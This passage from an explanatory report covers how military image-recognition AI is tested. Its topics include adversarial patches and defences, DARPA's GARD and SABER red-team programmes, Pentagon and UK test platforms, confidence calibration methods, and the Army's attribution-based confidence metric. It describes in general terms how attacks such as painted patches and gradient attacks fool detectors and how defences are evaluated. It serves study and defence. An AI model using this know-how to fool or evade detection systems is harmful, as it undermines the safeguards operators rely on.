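| Scene | Patch on roof? | Undefended detector | Detector with ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | No | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Side street | Yes | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Motion blur | No | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Motion blur | Yes | 0.11 | 0.59 |

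The defence helps greatly against the patches, but with motion blur and no patch, it lowers the average score from 0.92 to 0.65. Testing the detector only on the original side-street scenes, without blur, would have missed that drop. The figures are average scores, not the share of cars found, and scores vary a lot from image to image. The researchers also tried patches placed around a car, which had little effect. But they used an existing set, because making new ones designed to beat the defence would have taken over 600 times the resources needed to make such patches for the roof, which a determined opponent might be willing to spend.

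Three hundred failed attempts with known patches do not show that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of success, because the attacker can keep trying new patches until one works.

### What GARD and SABER set out to measure

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's high-risk research, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) said existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. GARD was to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, find defences that work against broad categories of attack, and build a testbed to measure those defences. The testbed would use scenarios because, according to DARPA's *GARD*, the usual measures of robustness were simplistic and possibly irrelevant to security.

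GARD's clearest public finding, reported by DARPA (2021), is that developers often believe a defence will work against a range of attacks, but it fails when the attack changes slightly. Google researchers therefore released a set of deliberately broken defences so that evaluators could practise finding the faults. The programme also released Armory, a testbed for running repeatable attacks in realistic scenarios. It released APRICOT as well, and further developed IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

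GARD was winding down by early 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against noise and physical attacks. Anyone can use the tools to check claims about particular defences, but DARPA's public accounts of GARD give no figure for how much harder it became to fool any military system.

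DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to test attacks on AI in the field rather than the laboratory. It aims to build a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy, to attack ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. *SABER* notes that researchers usually test attacks in much more controlled surroundings than a battlefield, and that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

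Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work focused too much on the model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the model's development. DARPA is particularly interested in how an enemy might combine such attacks. For example, jamming a radio link might degrade an image enough for a patch that fails on a clear image to work.

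SIGNAL Media describes a plan lasting about two years. After four months of preparation, the red team attacks unmanned ground vehicles in four exercises over nine months. These exercises are also meant to set baseline measures for attackers and defenders. The team then repeats the process with drones and writes up its tactics and procedures. Baselines would be useful because a successful attack is hard to interpret without knowing how often the vehicle fails when it isn't under attack. DARPA has publicly described SABER's aims and methods but not its results, including how often the red team has succeeded.

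### The Pentagon's shared test tools

Many military programmes have built their own test software, often incompatible with everyone else's. The CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC, supplies common tools instead. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of slides, lists 11 of them, including these:

| Tool | Developer | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | IBM | Attacks and defences |
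| Armory | Two Six Technologies | Large-scale tests of attacks and defences |
| Natural Robustness Toolkit | Kitware | Realistic image changes, based on models of sensors |
| Dataset analysis metrics library | ARiA | Similarity, drift and complexity of datasets |
| XAI Toolkit | Kitware | Maps of which parts of an image influenced a result |
| RealLabel | MORSE Corp | Possible mistakes in the true labels |

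DARPA and JATIC have both funded *Armory-library*, Two Six Technologies' successor to GARD's testbed. Ordinary corruption tests may add blur unlike what a particular camera would produce. The sensor-based toolkit addresses this weakness, but it still needs checking against real images from that camera.

JATIC covers only model testing, and began with models that classify images or detect objects. The CDAO has separate guidance on testing the integrated system, its human users and its performance in operations. A programme could therefore run every JATIC tool on a drone's classifier and still not know whether the crew can use it.

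According to the CDAO slides, its testers have learned that teams almost certainly split their data between training and testing wrongly the first time, so they should hold some data back. They have also learned that the measures teams start with will not be the right ones. Five of the 11 tools were already open source in 2024, and government staff and some affiliated research centres could get the rest. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* still lists the programme. Neither document contains scores for any military model.

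### Britain's AI Model Arena

The British equivalent is the AI Model Arena, a platform for comparing suppliers, which the UK Ministry of Defence announced in November 2025 in *Launching the AI Model Arena*. The Defence AI Centre developed it with Advai, a British testing company, and a government investment fund. It can assess up to 100 models at once, and scores them on performance, reliability, robustness and security against requirements such as those of JSP 936, the ministry's policy on dependable AI. It went live in March 2026, according to *AI in defence when supplier guardrails meet operational reality*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

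Advai (2025) argues for testing models in mission scenarios with incomplete data, changing conditions and attempts at deception, because developers can train models to do well on known benchmarks. The argument is reasonable, but Advai sells such tests. The OECD's *Advai assurance of computer vision AI in the security industry* lists limits of the company's approach in an earlier, civilian case. The approach does not cover every possible attack, making a model more resilient may reduce its accuracy, and any update to the model requires a new assessment.

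Comparing many models also tends to overstate the accuracy of the best one. Suppose 100 models are all exactly 90% accurate, and each labels 400 independent images. Their measured accuracies will typically vary by about 1.5 percentage points. If the results vary independently, the best will score about 94% by luck alone. Using the same images for every model reduces the effect, because the same ones will be hard for all of them, but the winner will probably still score lower on new images. Testing on new images at each stage helps with this, and also when suppliers revise their models after feedback.

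The ministry describes the Arena as an early filter before the fuller tests that precede deployment. One example of its use is a competition in autumn 2026. Stotles' *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* values the competition at £2.5 million and gives its task as detecting military objects, with later improvement using representative data and feedback from live exercises. Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, lists a first stage from 16 September to 11 October, a second ending on 30 October, and a third in early 2027. The ministry has published the Arena's scoring categories, but no scores from the Arena or from the Royal Navy trial it builds on.

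### A test blueprint for cyber-defence agents

Some military AI does not process images, so it cannot be tested by blurring them. Dstl's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, for example, develops software agents that protect military networks by themselves. QinetiQ, a British defence company, wrote a six-phase blueprint for testing these agents and tried it on some that three other firms had trained.

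The agents were trained and first tested in PrimAITE, a fairly simple simulation of a military communications network. The best one was then tested in PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment. Both contained simulated users and two types of attacker. QinetiQ measured how far the network's users achieved their mission objectives, rather than how many attacks were blocked. It compared performance with no attack or defence, under attack, after the agent had tried to recover the network, and with the agent running but no attacker present.

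The last case, in which the agent runs when there is no attack, is easy to forget. Suppose, as an invented example, that without the agent users deliver 95% of their messages on time in normal conditions and 60% under attack. With the agent, they deliver 90% in normal conditions and 85% under attack. The agent recovers 25 of the 35 points lost to the attack but lowers on-time delivery by five points the rest of the time, perhaps because it cuts off harmless users. Running it continuously improves on-time delivery overall only if the network is under attack more than a sixth of the time.

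QinetiQ found gaps between the simulation and the more realistic environment, and traced them to differences in how the two were configured. It concluded that more varied training could make future agents more robust. It has published the method and these general findings, but no figures for how well the agents performed or how much their performance changed between the two environments.

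## Do a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right?

Test results describe a model's performance over many inputs, but an operator has to decide whether to believe a single label on a screen. Often the only guide is the confidence score beside it. In unfamiliar conditions that score can be badly wrong, as the US Air Force found in one experiment.

### The Air Force targeting experiment

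In late 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well under perfect conditions, with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%. He attributed the problem to the training data rather than the algorithm.

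Very little else is public. Defense One does not name the program or its developer, or give the number of images. It also doesn't explain the 90%, which could be the average score or the share of outputs whose score passed some threshold. The number of images matters because five right answers out of 20 would be compatible with a true accuracy between 9% and 49%, while 250 out of 1,000 would narrow that range to 22% to 28%. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the published account doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

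Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) summarised the story on 13 December and credited Defense One. Defense One reports only that Simpson spoke "on Monday". He probably made the remarks at a defence intelligence conference where he spoke on Monday 6 December (Scrinopskie, 2021, *Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, USAF Delivers Remarks at DoDIIS21*). No technical report on the experiment appears to be public, so Simpson's account is a useful warning from a well-placed official, but outsiders cannot check the result.

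### What a softmax score measures

The softmax formula turned the imagined vehicle classifier's raw numbers of 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5 into scores of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The formula does not compare those scores with how often the classifier is right. Doubling all three raw numbers would leave the label unchanged but raise its score to 0.99.

Training does give the scores some meaning. Suppose that 80% of blurred images of a certain kind show trucks and the rest show cars. The average training penalty on these images is 0.50 if the network scores "truck" at 0.80, and 0.64 if it scores "truck" at 0.95, so training pushes the score towards the true frequency. With unlimited data from the conditions in which the network is used, its scores would tend to match the true frequencies.

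A large network can label almost all its training images correctly. After that, training can reduce the penalty mainly by enlarging the raw numbers, which pushes the scores towards one even if accuracy on new images does not rise to match. Training also does not correct the scores on kinds of image that it never includes, such as missiles seen from above.

### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, testers sort a model's outputs into *bins* by the score of the reported label. In each bin, they compare the average score with the share of labels that are right. The *expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

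ECE = sum over all bins *b* of (*n_b* / *N*) × |accuracy in *b* − average score in *b*|

Here *n_b* is the number of outputs in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a classifier scores 100 images at 0.95 and gets 80 right, and scores another 100 at 0.60 and gets 55 right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and each bin holds half the images, so

ECE = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10

An ECE of zero means the scores match the accuracy in every bin. ECE doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. If the classifier had got 65 of the second group right instead of 55, that group's scores would be too low instead of too high, but the ECE would still be 0.10. Testers therefore often also report the average score minus the accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model.

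The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In the version with 65 right, putting all 200 images in a single bin would let the errors partly cancel and halve the ECE to 0.05. Small samples can inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model scores ten images at 0.90, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.07 between the stated probability and the share it gets right. ECE is therefore a poor measure for rare conditions with few images.

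A low ECE for the whole test set can also hide serious miscalibration in one condition. In the imagined classifier's first test, its average score was only 1.5 percentage points above its accuracy overall, but 37 points above it in smoke.

### A calibrated score can be uninformative

Suppose classifier A gives every label a score of 0.80, and 80% of its labels are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its scores can't help an operator decide which labels to doubt. Classifier B is also right 80% of the time. It gives half its labels a score of 0.99, and 99% of those are right. It gives the other half a score of 0.61, and 61% of those are right. Its ECE is also zero, but an operator can act on the first half and check the second.

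One measure of this difference, called *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for A, which is no better than chance, and about 0.8 for B. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and the ability to separate right labels from wrong ones. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the Brier score is 0.16 for A and 0.12 for B.

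In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) make this point against using ECE to rank methods that correct a model's scores. The easiest correction replaces every prediction with the overall frequency of each label, which gives rough calibration but destroys all the useful information. They instead rank methods by how much each improves the Brier score. In nearly 2,000 experiments, methods that sort scores into bins tended to score well on ECE while making the predictions worse overall.

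### Temperature scaling

The most common correction, *temperature scaling*, divides all the raw numbers by one number, the temperature *T*, before applying softmax:

score of label *i* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / (sum of exp(*zⱼ*/*T*) over all labels *j*)

With *T* = 2, the raw numbers 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5 become 2.0, 0.75 and 0.25, and the top score falls from 0.90 to 0.68. As *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes, the order of the labels stays the same, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest penalty on labelled images they didn't use in training. A few hundred images are usually enough to fit one number.

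The method gives the same answer, apart from rounding, if the logarithms of the published scores are used instead of the raw numbers. A military customer could therefore recalibrate a contractor's classifier without seeing its weights, provided the contractor supplies the scores for all the labels.

Temperature scaling and similar methods work well when the new data resemble the old. In *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical image models, these methods cut ECE by 54–77% in six tests, in one case from 0.150 to 0.034, and hardly changed AUROC. Berta and colleagues found that several newer methods beat temperature scaling on images. The best one fits many parameters instead of one, with safeguards against overfitting the calibration data. Two methods with as many parameters but weaker safeguards barely improved on temperature scaling.

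A single temperature cannot correct daylight and smoke separately. Nor can it correct for conditions that are missing from the images used to fit it. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on satellite and aerial images, which are closer to military use than most benchmarks. They took 16 existing image networks, trained a simple final layer for each one on four sets of labelled images, and fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per set. Then they added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. At the third level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and temperature scaling made no useful difference:

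| Networks first trained on | ECE, clean images | ECE, level 3 cloud | ECE, level 3 cloud, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| General photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Almost every network became overconfident. The networks trained on overhead images were as well calibrated as the others on clean images but worse calibrated in cloud. The ranking of the 16 networks by expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking in cloud (rank correlation 0.07), so clean tests would have given a customer almost no help in choosing a network for cloudy conditions. The effect depended on the type of disturbance. At the third level of motion blur, average accuracy was still 66%, and 13 of the 16 networks had an ECE below 0.2.

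Lehmann and colleagues used synthetic clouds and did not try retraining the whole networks, which might have changed the result. But other studies have also found large errors. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE above 0.55 for networks trained on photographs and tested on sketches. Its correction method, designed for such shifts, often reduced the ECE to below 0.15, but a typical gap of 10 or 15 percentage points between confidence and accuracy would still be a problem for anyone choosing targets.

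### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that developers train separately, usually from different random starting weights, and whose scores they average. If three networks score "armoured vehicle" at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the ensemble's score is 0.75. The disagreement suggests that the training images left the label for this image unclear. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as one, and running them may be too much for the processor on a small drone.

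Ensembles have a good record, even though networks trained on the same images tend to fail together. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues in which ensembles consistently did better than other methods under distribution shift.

More recent results are mixed. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ensembles were clearly better than a single network at recognising images unlike the training data, but the single network was hard to beat at picking out likely mistakes on ordinary images. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) added noise, blur and fog to street scenes and found that ensembles alone did not reliably correct the scores.

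Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembles helped somewhat in moderate cloud but left most of the calibration error. For one network, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at the third cloud level and raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. But they trained five versions of only the final layer, so the members of each ensemble shared the rest of the network. The predictions of five fully separate networks might differ more, which might improve calibration.

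### Evidential deep learning

When a network's raw outputs for three vehicle types are equal, softmax gives each type a score of one third. From these scores, an operator can't tell whether the image resembles all three types or none of them. *Evidential deep learning* is designed to distinguish these cases. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the method turns the network's outputs into non-negative amounts of evidence for each label. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible sets of label probabilities.

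In the usual version with *K* labels, the calculation adds 1 to the evidence *eᵢ* for each label and sums the results to get the total *S*. Then

score of label *i* = (*eᵢ* + 1) / *S*

uncertainty = *K* / *S*

Here are three invented outputs from the vehicle classifier:

| Image | Evidence for armoured vehicle, truck, car | Scores | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of an armoured vehicle | 27, 0, 0 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.10 |
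| Armoured vehicle or truck, seen end-on | 13, 13, 1 | 0.47, 0.47, 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Object unlike any training image | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |

In the second case, there is plenty of evidence but it conflicts, and another view of the vehicle may help. In the third, there is no evidence. The method is attractive for small processors because it needs only one network and one pass per image, but developers have to change the final layer and the training penalty and then retrain the network.

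DAIS, a research alliance whose members included the US Army Research Laboratory, the UK's Dstl, IBM and universities in both countries, studied evidential deep learning for coalition operations, in which partners share little data and may have to use each other's AI. Its *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems* argues that troops can quickly learn when to trust such systems only if the systems show the limits of their knowledge. The alliance's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends evidential deep learning for target classification. It reports that the method detected out-of-distribution inputs in many applications, and that accuracy rose when people took over the most uncertain cases. But the alliance had tested its initial methods only on simulated and academic data, and said suitable military datasets still had to be developed.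 *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, still lists measuring uncertainty as future work.

The method's weakness is that training does not guarantee the result in the third row of the table. Developers train the network on familiar images, and nothing in that training forces it to produce zero evidence for an unfamiliar one. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* cites a related 2022 result showing that two evidential models can have the same training loss and still report different uncertainties, so training alone does not determine the uncertainty a model reports.

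Independent tests support the critics. Hofman and colleagues found that two evidential methods were consistently worse than a single ordinary network at identifying likely mistakes, and among the worst at recognising unfamiliar images. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six methods, including ensembles and evidential learning, on three artificial datasets. All six were reasonably well calibrated on data like the training data, but none of the deep-learning methods consistently became less certain far from it. The researchers warn against generalising from such a small study, but its datasets were simple and fully known, so messy data is unlikely to explain the failure.

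### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* produces prediction sets, the lists of possible labels that Aaron Roth described to the US Army's workshop. In the *split* version, testers set aside labelled examples that they did not use in training and use them to choose a threshold. With 99 such examples and a target of 90%, the steps are:

1. For each example, subtract the score of the true label from one. A large result means that the model gave the truth a low score.
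2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.90, rounding up if necessary, to get 90. The 90th smallest result is the threshold.
4. For a new image, list every label for which one minus its score is no greater than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.70, the list contains every label that scores at least 0.30. An image whose labels score 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 gets a list with one label, "armoured vehicle". An image whose labels score 0.48, 0.40 and 0.12 gets a list with two, "armoured vehicle" and "truck".

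The method works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order. Its result therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the others, in which case the set contains the true label. This holds for any model, but a poor model produces larger sets. Roth treats the size of a set as one measure of uncertainty.

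The guarantee is an average over possible sets of calibration examples as well as over new images. With 99 examples, coverage typically varies by about three percentage points between sets, so one set might give a threshold whose true coverage is 87% or 93%. With 999 examples, coverage would vary by about one point.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns, as Roth does, that average coverage can hide poor coverage of one kind of input. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets with one label, which troops are most likely to act on. Suppose a fifth of the sets list all three labels and the rest list only one. The three-label sets always contain the right answer, so the single labels need to be right only 87.5% of the time for overall coverage to reach 90%.

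Testers can calculate a separate threshold for each condition. A 90% target needs at least nine examples from that condition, and a 99% target needs at least 99. With only that many examples, the threshold is the worst result among them, so the lists may be too long to be useful. A person or another program must also recognise during the mission that an image contains smoke.

Roth also told the workshop that the guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift. If only 60% of true labels in heavy smoke score at least 0.30, a threshold of 0.70 gives 60% coverage there, regardless of the target coverage. A threshold calibrated on oblique views would have provided no coverage guarantee for the Air Force's overhead sensor.

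*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* describes two ways to adapt the method. *Weighted* conformal prediction weights each calibration example by how much more common its kind is in use than in the calibration data. If smoke makes up 5% of the calibration images but 30% of those in use, each smoke image gets a weight of six. Testers need an estimate of that ratio and at least some smoke images in the calibration data. *Adaptive* conformal prediction adjusts the permitted error rate after every output. For example, it might lower the rate by 0.009 after each miss and raise it by 0.001 after each success, so that misses settle at about one in ten over a long period. This requires the true label soon after each output. A factory can often supply that, but a drone unit may never learn what a vehicle on a distant road was.

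### When to withhold a label

A system can also *abstain*, which means that it withholds a label and leaves the decision to a person or another sensor. The usual rule is to abstain when the score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the errors among the labels that remain, but also reduces *coverage*, here meaning the share of images that receive a label. An invented classifier might do this on 1,000 images:

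| Lowest score shown | Images labelled | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.80 | 850 | 51 | 6% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 3 | 1% |

The first step withholds 150 labels to remove 49 errors, or about three labels per error. The last step withholds 300 to remove nine, or about 33 per error. Somebody has to look at all the withheld images, which are likely to be the hardest ones. Their number may rise sharply in smoke, when the crew is busiest.

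If a model's scores are well calibrated, users can set the threshold for acting on them by comparing how bad an error would be with how bad a referral would be. Suppose acting on a wrong label is 20 times as bad as referring an image to a person. Acting then makes sense only if the chance of error is below 1 in 20, which means a score above 0.95. In *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Reed, a US Air Force major, proposed a rule of this kind for tracking objects in space. Software would update the official catalogue by itself when its certainty is above 95%. Between 75% and 95%, it could look for a match in signals intelligence or ask a person to check. Commanders would set such limits in advance, and a military standard would require every piece of data to include a figure for its uncertainty.

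Such limits are only as reliable as the scores they are applied to. Only about a quarter of all the outputs in the Air Force experiment were right. If the 90% was a typical score, many outputs would still have fallen into Reed's middle band, and any above 0.95 would have gone through with no human check.

Lehmann and colleagues tested abstention under the same artificial cloud, noise and blur. On clean images, withholding the least confident 10% of labels improved the accuracy of the rest. As the disturbances grew, this gain disappeared, and for a few networks withholding labels slightly lowered accuracy. They also measured how far each network's ranking of its outputs by confidence fell short of a perfect ranking, across all possible thresholds. The average shortfall, which would be zero for a perfect ranking, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud. Raising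 the threshold would not have solved the problem, because many wrong labels had high scores.

They suggest looking for signs of shift inside the network rather than in its final scores, for instance by measuring how far an image's internal representation is from those of the training images. The US Army Research Laboratory studied another alternative, which uses how much each part of the input contributes to the label.

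## How did the US Army Research Laboratory's confidence metric work, and how well?

The laboratory's method, *attribution-based confidence* (ABC), alters the parts of an input that contributed most to a label and counts how often the network still gives the same label. Jha, Raj and colleagues presented it in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in December 2019. Three of the eight researchers worked at the Army laboratory, and the others worked at two American universities and SRI International, a research institute in California. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme helped fund the work.

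The U.S. Army's *Army researchers measure reliability, confidence for next-gen AI* (2020) describes ABC as a metric that could assess both reliability and confidence. Only "confidence" is accurate, because ABC scores a single output and does not estimate the system's reliability.

### A score without extra data

Most ways of correcting or replacing a softmax score need something besides the trained network, such as held-out labelled images, extra networks or the training data. A military user may have none of these, for instance because a contractor owns the data. Jha and colleagues wanted a score that needs only the trained network and the image. A low score could then indicate distribution shift or an attack, or cause the wider system to override the network.

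The user still needs access to the network's internal calculations, not just the labels it returns. The attribution methods in the paper use those calculations to determine how the network's output responds to tiny changes in each pixel.

### Dividing the output among pixels

*Attribution* divides a network's raw number for a label among the input's features, which for an image are its pixels. It measures each pixel's contribution relative to a *baseline*, usually an all-black image. A pixel's attribution is positive if the pixel raised the number and negative if it lowered it.

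Jha and colleagues mainly used *integrated gradients*. The computer starts with the black image and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the real one. At each step, it calculates how fast the raw number *F* would rise if one pixel became slightly brighter. It averages these slopes and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness:

*Aⱼ* = (*xⱼ* − *bⱼ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼ*F*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) dα

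Here *xⱼ* is the value of pixel *j* in the image, *bⱼ* is its value in the baseline, ∂ⱼ*F* is the slope for that pixel, and α runs from 0 (the black image) to 1 (the real one).

Suppose a simple network takes two pixels as input, and its raw number is ten times the product of their brightnesses. If these are 0.5 and 0.8, the raw number is 4. The average slope for the first pixel is 4, so its attribution is 0.5 × 4, or 2. The average slope for the second is 2.5, so its attribution is 0.8 × 2.5, also 2. The equal split makes sense, because the raw number would be zero if either brightness were zero. The two attributions add up to 4, the difference between the outputs for the image and for the baseline. Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness. It comes from Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members.

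### The algorithm

ABC uses the attributions to decide which pixels to alter:

1. Run the network on the input and record its label.
2. Calculate the attribution *Aⱼ* of every feature for that label.
3. Give each feature a probability, *P*(*xⱼ*) = |*Aⱼ*/*xⱼ*| / (sum of |*Aₖ*/*xₖ*| over all features *k*).
4. Make *S* altered copies of the input, setting feature *j* to its baseline value with probability *P*(*xⱼ*).
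5. Run the network on the copies. The ABC score is the share of them that keep the original label.

Here is an invented input with three features:

| Feature | Value | Attribution | Size of attribution ÷ value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

Suppose each copy changes one feature, and only changing feature 1 flips the label from "armoured vehicle" to "truck". The expected score is then 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The score would typically vary from one run to the next by about 0.05 with 100 copies and about 0.015 with 1,000 copies.

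Choosing the features with equal probability would give an expected score of 0.67. The difference is much larger for a real image. If only 50 of 50,000 pixels can change the label, choosing evenly would miss them 999 times in 1,000, and almost every image would score close to one. Weighting the choice towards influential pixels is meant to give a lower, more cautious score, but it does so only if the attributions are right. If feature 3 were the one that flipped the label, the weighted score would be 0.90, higher than the 0.67 from choosing evenly.

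Because the formula divides by the feature's value, it picks the dimmer of features 1 and 2 twice as often, even though they have the same attribution and blacking out either should lower the raw number by a similar amount. For a pixel that is already black, the formula gives zero divided by zero. It would make sense to skip such pixels, since replacing black with black changes nothing.

The published steps also don't specify how much of the image to alter. The pixels' probabilities of being changed add up to one, so following the steps literally would change an average of one pixel per copy, which would rarely change a photograph's label. Jha and colleagues illustrate the method by masking the top 0.2% or 4% of pixels, so their program probably changed many more per copy. Anyone who reproduces ABC has to choose how many pixels to change, and that choice affects every score.

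The method needs no extra networks, but it still adds computation. Scoring an input from 100 copies of the input takes 100 runs of the network, plus the runs needed to compute the attributions, while an ensemble of five networks takes five runs.

### Digits, clothes and letters

Jha and colleagues trained a network on MNIST's handwritten digits, then tested it on pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST and letters in many typefaces from notMNIST. Of the ordinary digits, 70% scored above the 0.85 confidence threshold, compared with 19% of the clothing pictures and 26% of the letters.

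The scores therefore separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but with many mistakes. A system that accepted only labels scoring above 0.85 would reject 30% of ordinary digits, most of which the network had probably labelled correctly. It would accept about a fifth of the clothes and a quarter of the letters, and all of those labels would be wrong. In an even mixture of digits and letters, it would sort 72% of the images correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

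How useful this is depends on how many unfamiliar images arrive. These figures follow from the published percentages:

| Letters among all images | Letters among accepted images | Digits among rejected images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 98% |
| 10% | 4% | 78% |
| 50% | 27% | 29% |

When unfamiliar images are rare, nearly all the rejections are false alarms, and a crew would soon learn to ignore them. When unfamiliar images are common, more than a quarter of the accepted images are letters labeled as digits.

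The researchers also rotated the digits by up to 50 degrees and, in a harder version, placed them on random background pictures. Accuracy and the average ABC score both fell as the angle increased. This is encouraging because a gradual change in viewing angle is closer to what a drone encounters than a sudden switch from digits to shirts. But the paper gives these results only as plots and sample images, without a table of values, so readers cannot calculate a calibration error.

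### Attacks and patches

Most of the remaining experiments tested adversarial examples. On both MNIST and ImageNet, attacked images generally had lower ABC scores than clean ones. These results, too, appear only as plots. An earlier workshop paper by the same team, *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019), gives numbers for a simpler test. The team blacked out a fixed share of the pixels with the highest attributions and checked whether the label changed.

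For the physical attacks, they added digital versions of printable patches to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A patch designed to make the network report a banana succeeded on 347 of them, a toaster patch on 376 and a baseball patch on 747. They then masked the top 0.4% of pixels in the images where a patch had worked. The table compares the results with those for clean images and for attacks that spread small changes across the picture:

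| ImageNet photographs | Labels changed by masking the top 0.4% |
|---|---|
| Clean | 33% |
| Fast gradient sign attack, three strengths | 71–76% |
| Projected gradient descent | 71% |
| DeepFool | 95% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97% |
| Banana patch | 99.7% |
| Toaster patch | 98.1% |
| Baseball patch | 99.2% |

Masking changed the label on all but one of the 347 banana images. A patch has to outweigh the rest of the picture from a small area, so the highest attributions concentrate there, and masking a few of those pixels breaks its effect. This makes the method useful to the military, because an opponent can paint a patch on a roof far more easily than alter every pixel inside a camera. In a separate test with patch sizes from 25% to 40%, masking 0.4% changed nearly 80% of the labels, and smaller patches were easier to detect.

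The row for clean photographs is the most discouraging because it implies many false alarms. If ten of 1,000 images carried a successful patch, this test would catch all or nearly all ten but also raise about 327 false alarms. When only 0.1% of the pixels were masked, fewer clean labels changed, but the share was still high at 18%. On MNIST, masking the top 20% changed 19% of clean labels and between 53% and 72% of attacked ones, depending on the attack.

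The poster *Attribution-Based Confidence (ABC) for Deep Learning Models* (Jha, 2019) presents the patch percentages as evidence for ABC. But those percentages come from the fixed-mask test, whereas ABC scores a random sample of altered copies. For ABC, the 2019 paper shows only that most patched images had low scores.

### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS (2019) published the paper's anonymous reviews and the researchers' one-page reply. All the reviewers favoured acceptance, one only marginally. They liked the basic idea of judging a label by how easily it changes, but were less convinced by the mathematics and the comparisons.

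A reviewer questioned the theorem behind the sampling formula, which holds that *Aⱼ*/*xⱼ* approximates the network's sensitivity to feature *j* near the image. The researchers derive this by differentiating the attribution, which gives two terms, and dropping the one that contains a second derivative. The reviewer doubted that this was justified, because integrated gradients was designed for cases in which that term matters. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the raw number until the brightness reaches 0.5, then has no further effect. At full brightness, the network's local sensitivity to the pixel is zero but the pixel's attribution is not, so the theorem gives the wrong answer. The researchers replied that the attribution also levels off, though at a value above zero, and that they treat its rate of change as linear to avoid this effect. Their reply explains why they made the approximation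 but does not limit the size of the error.

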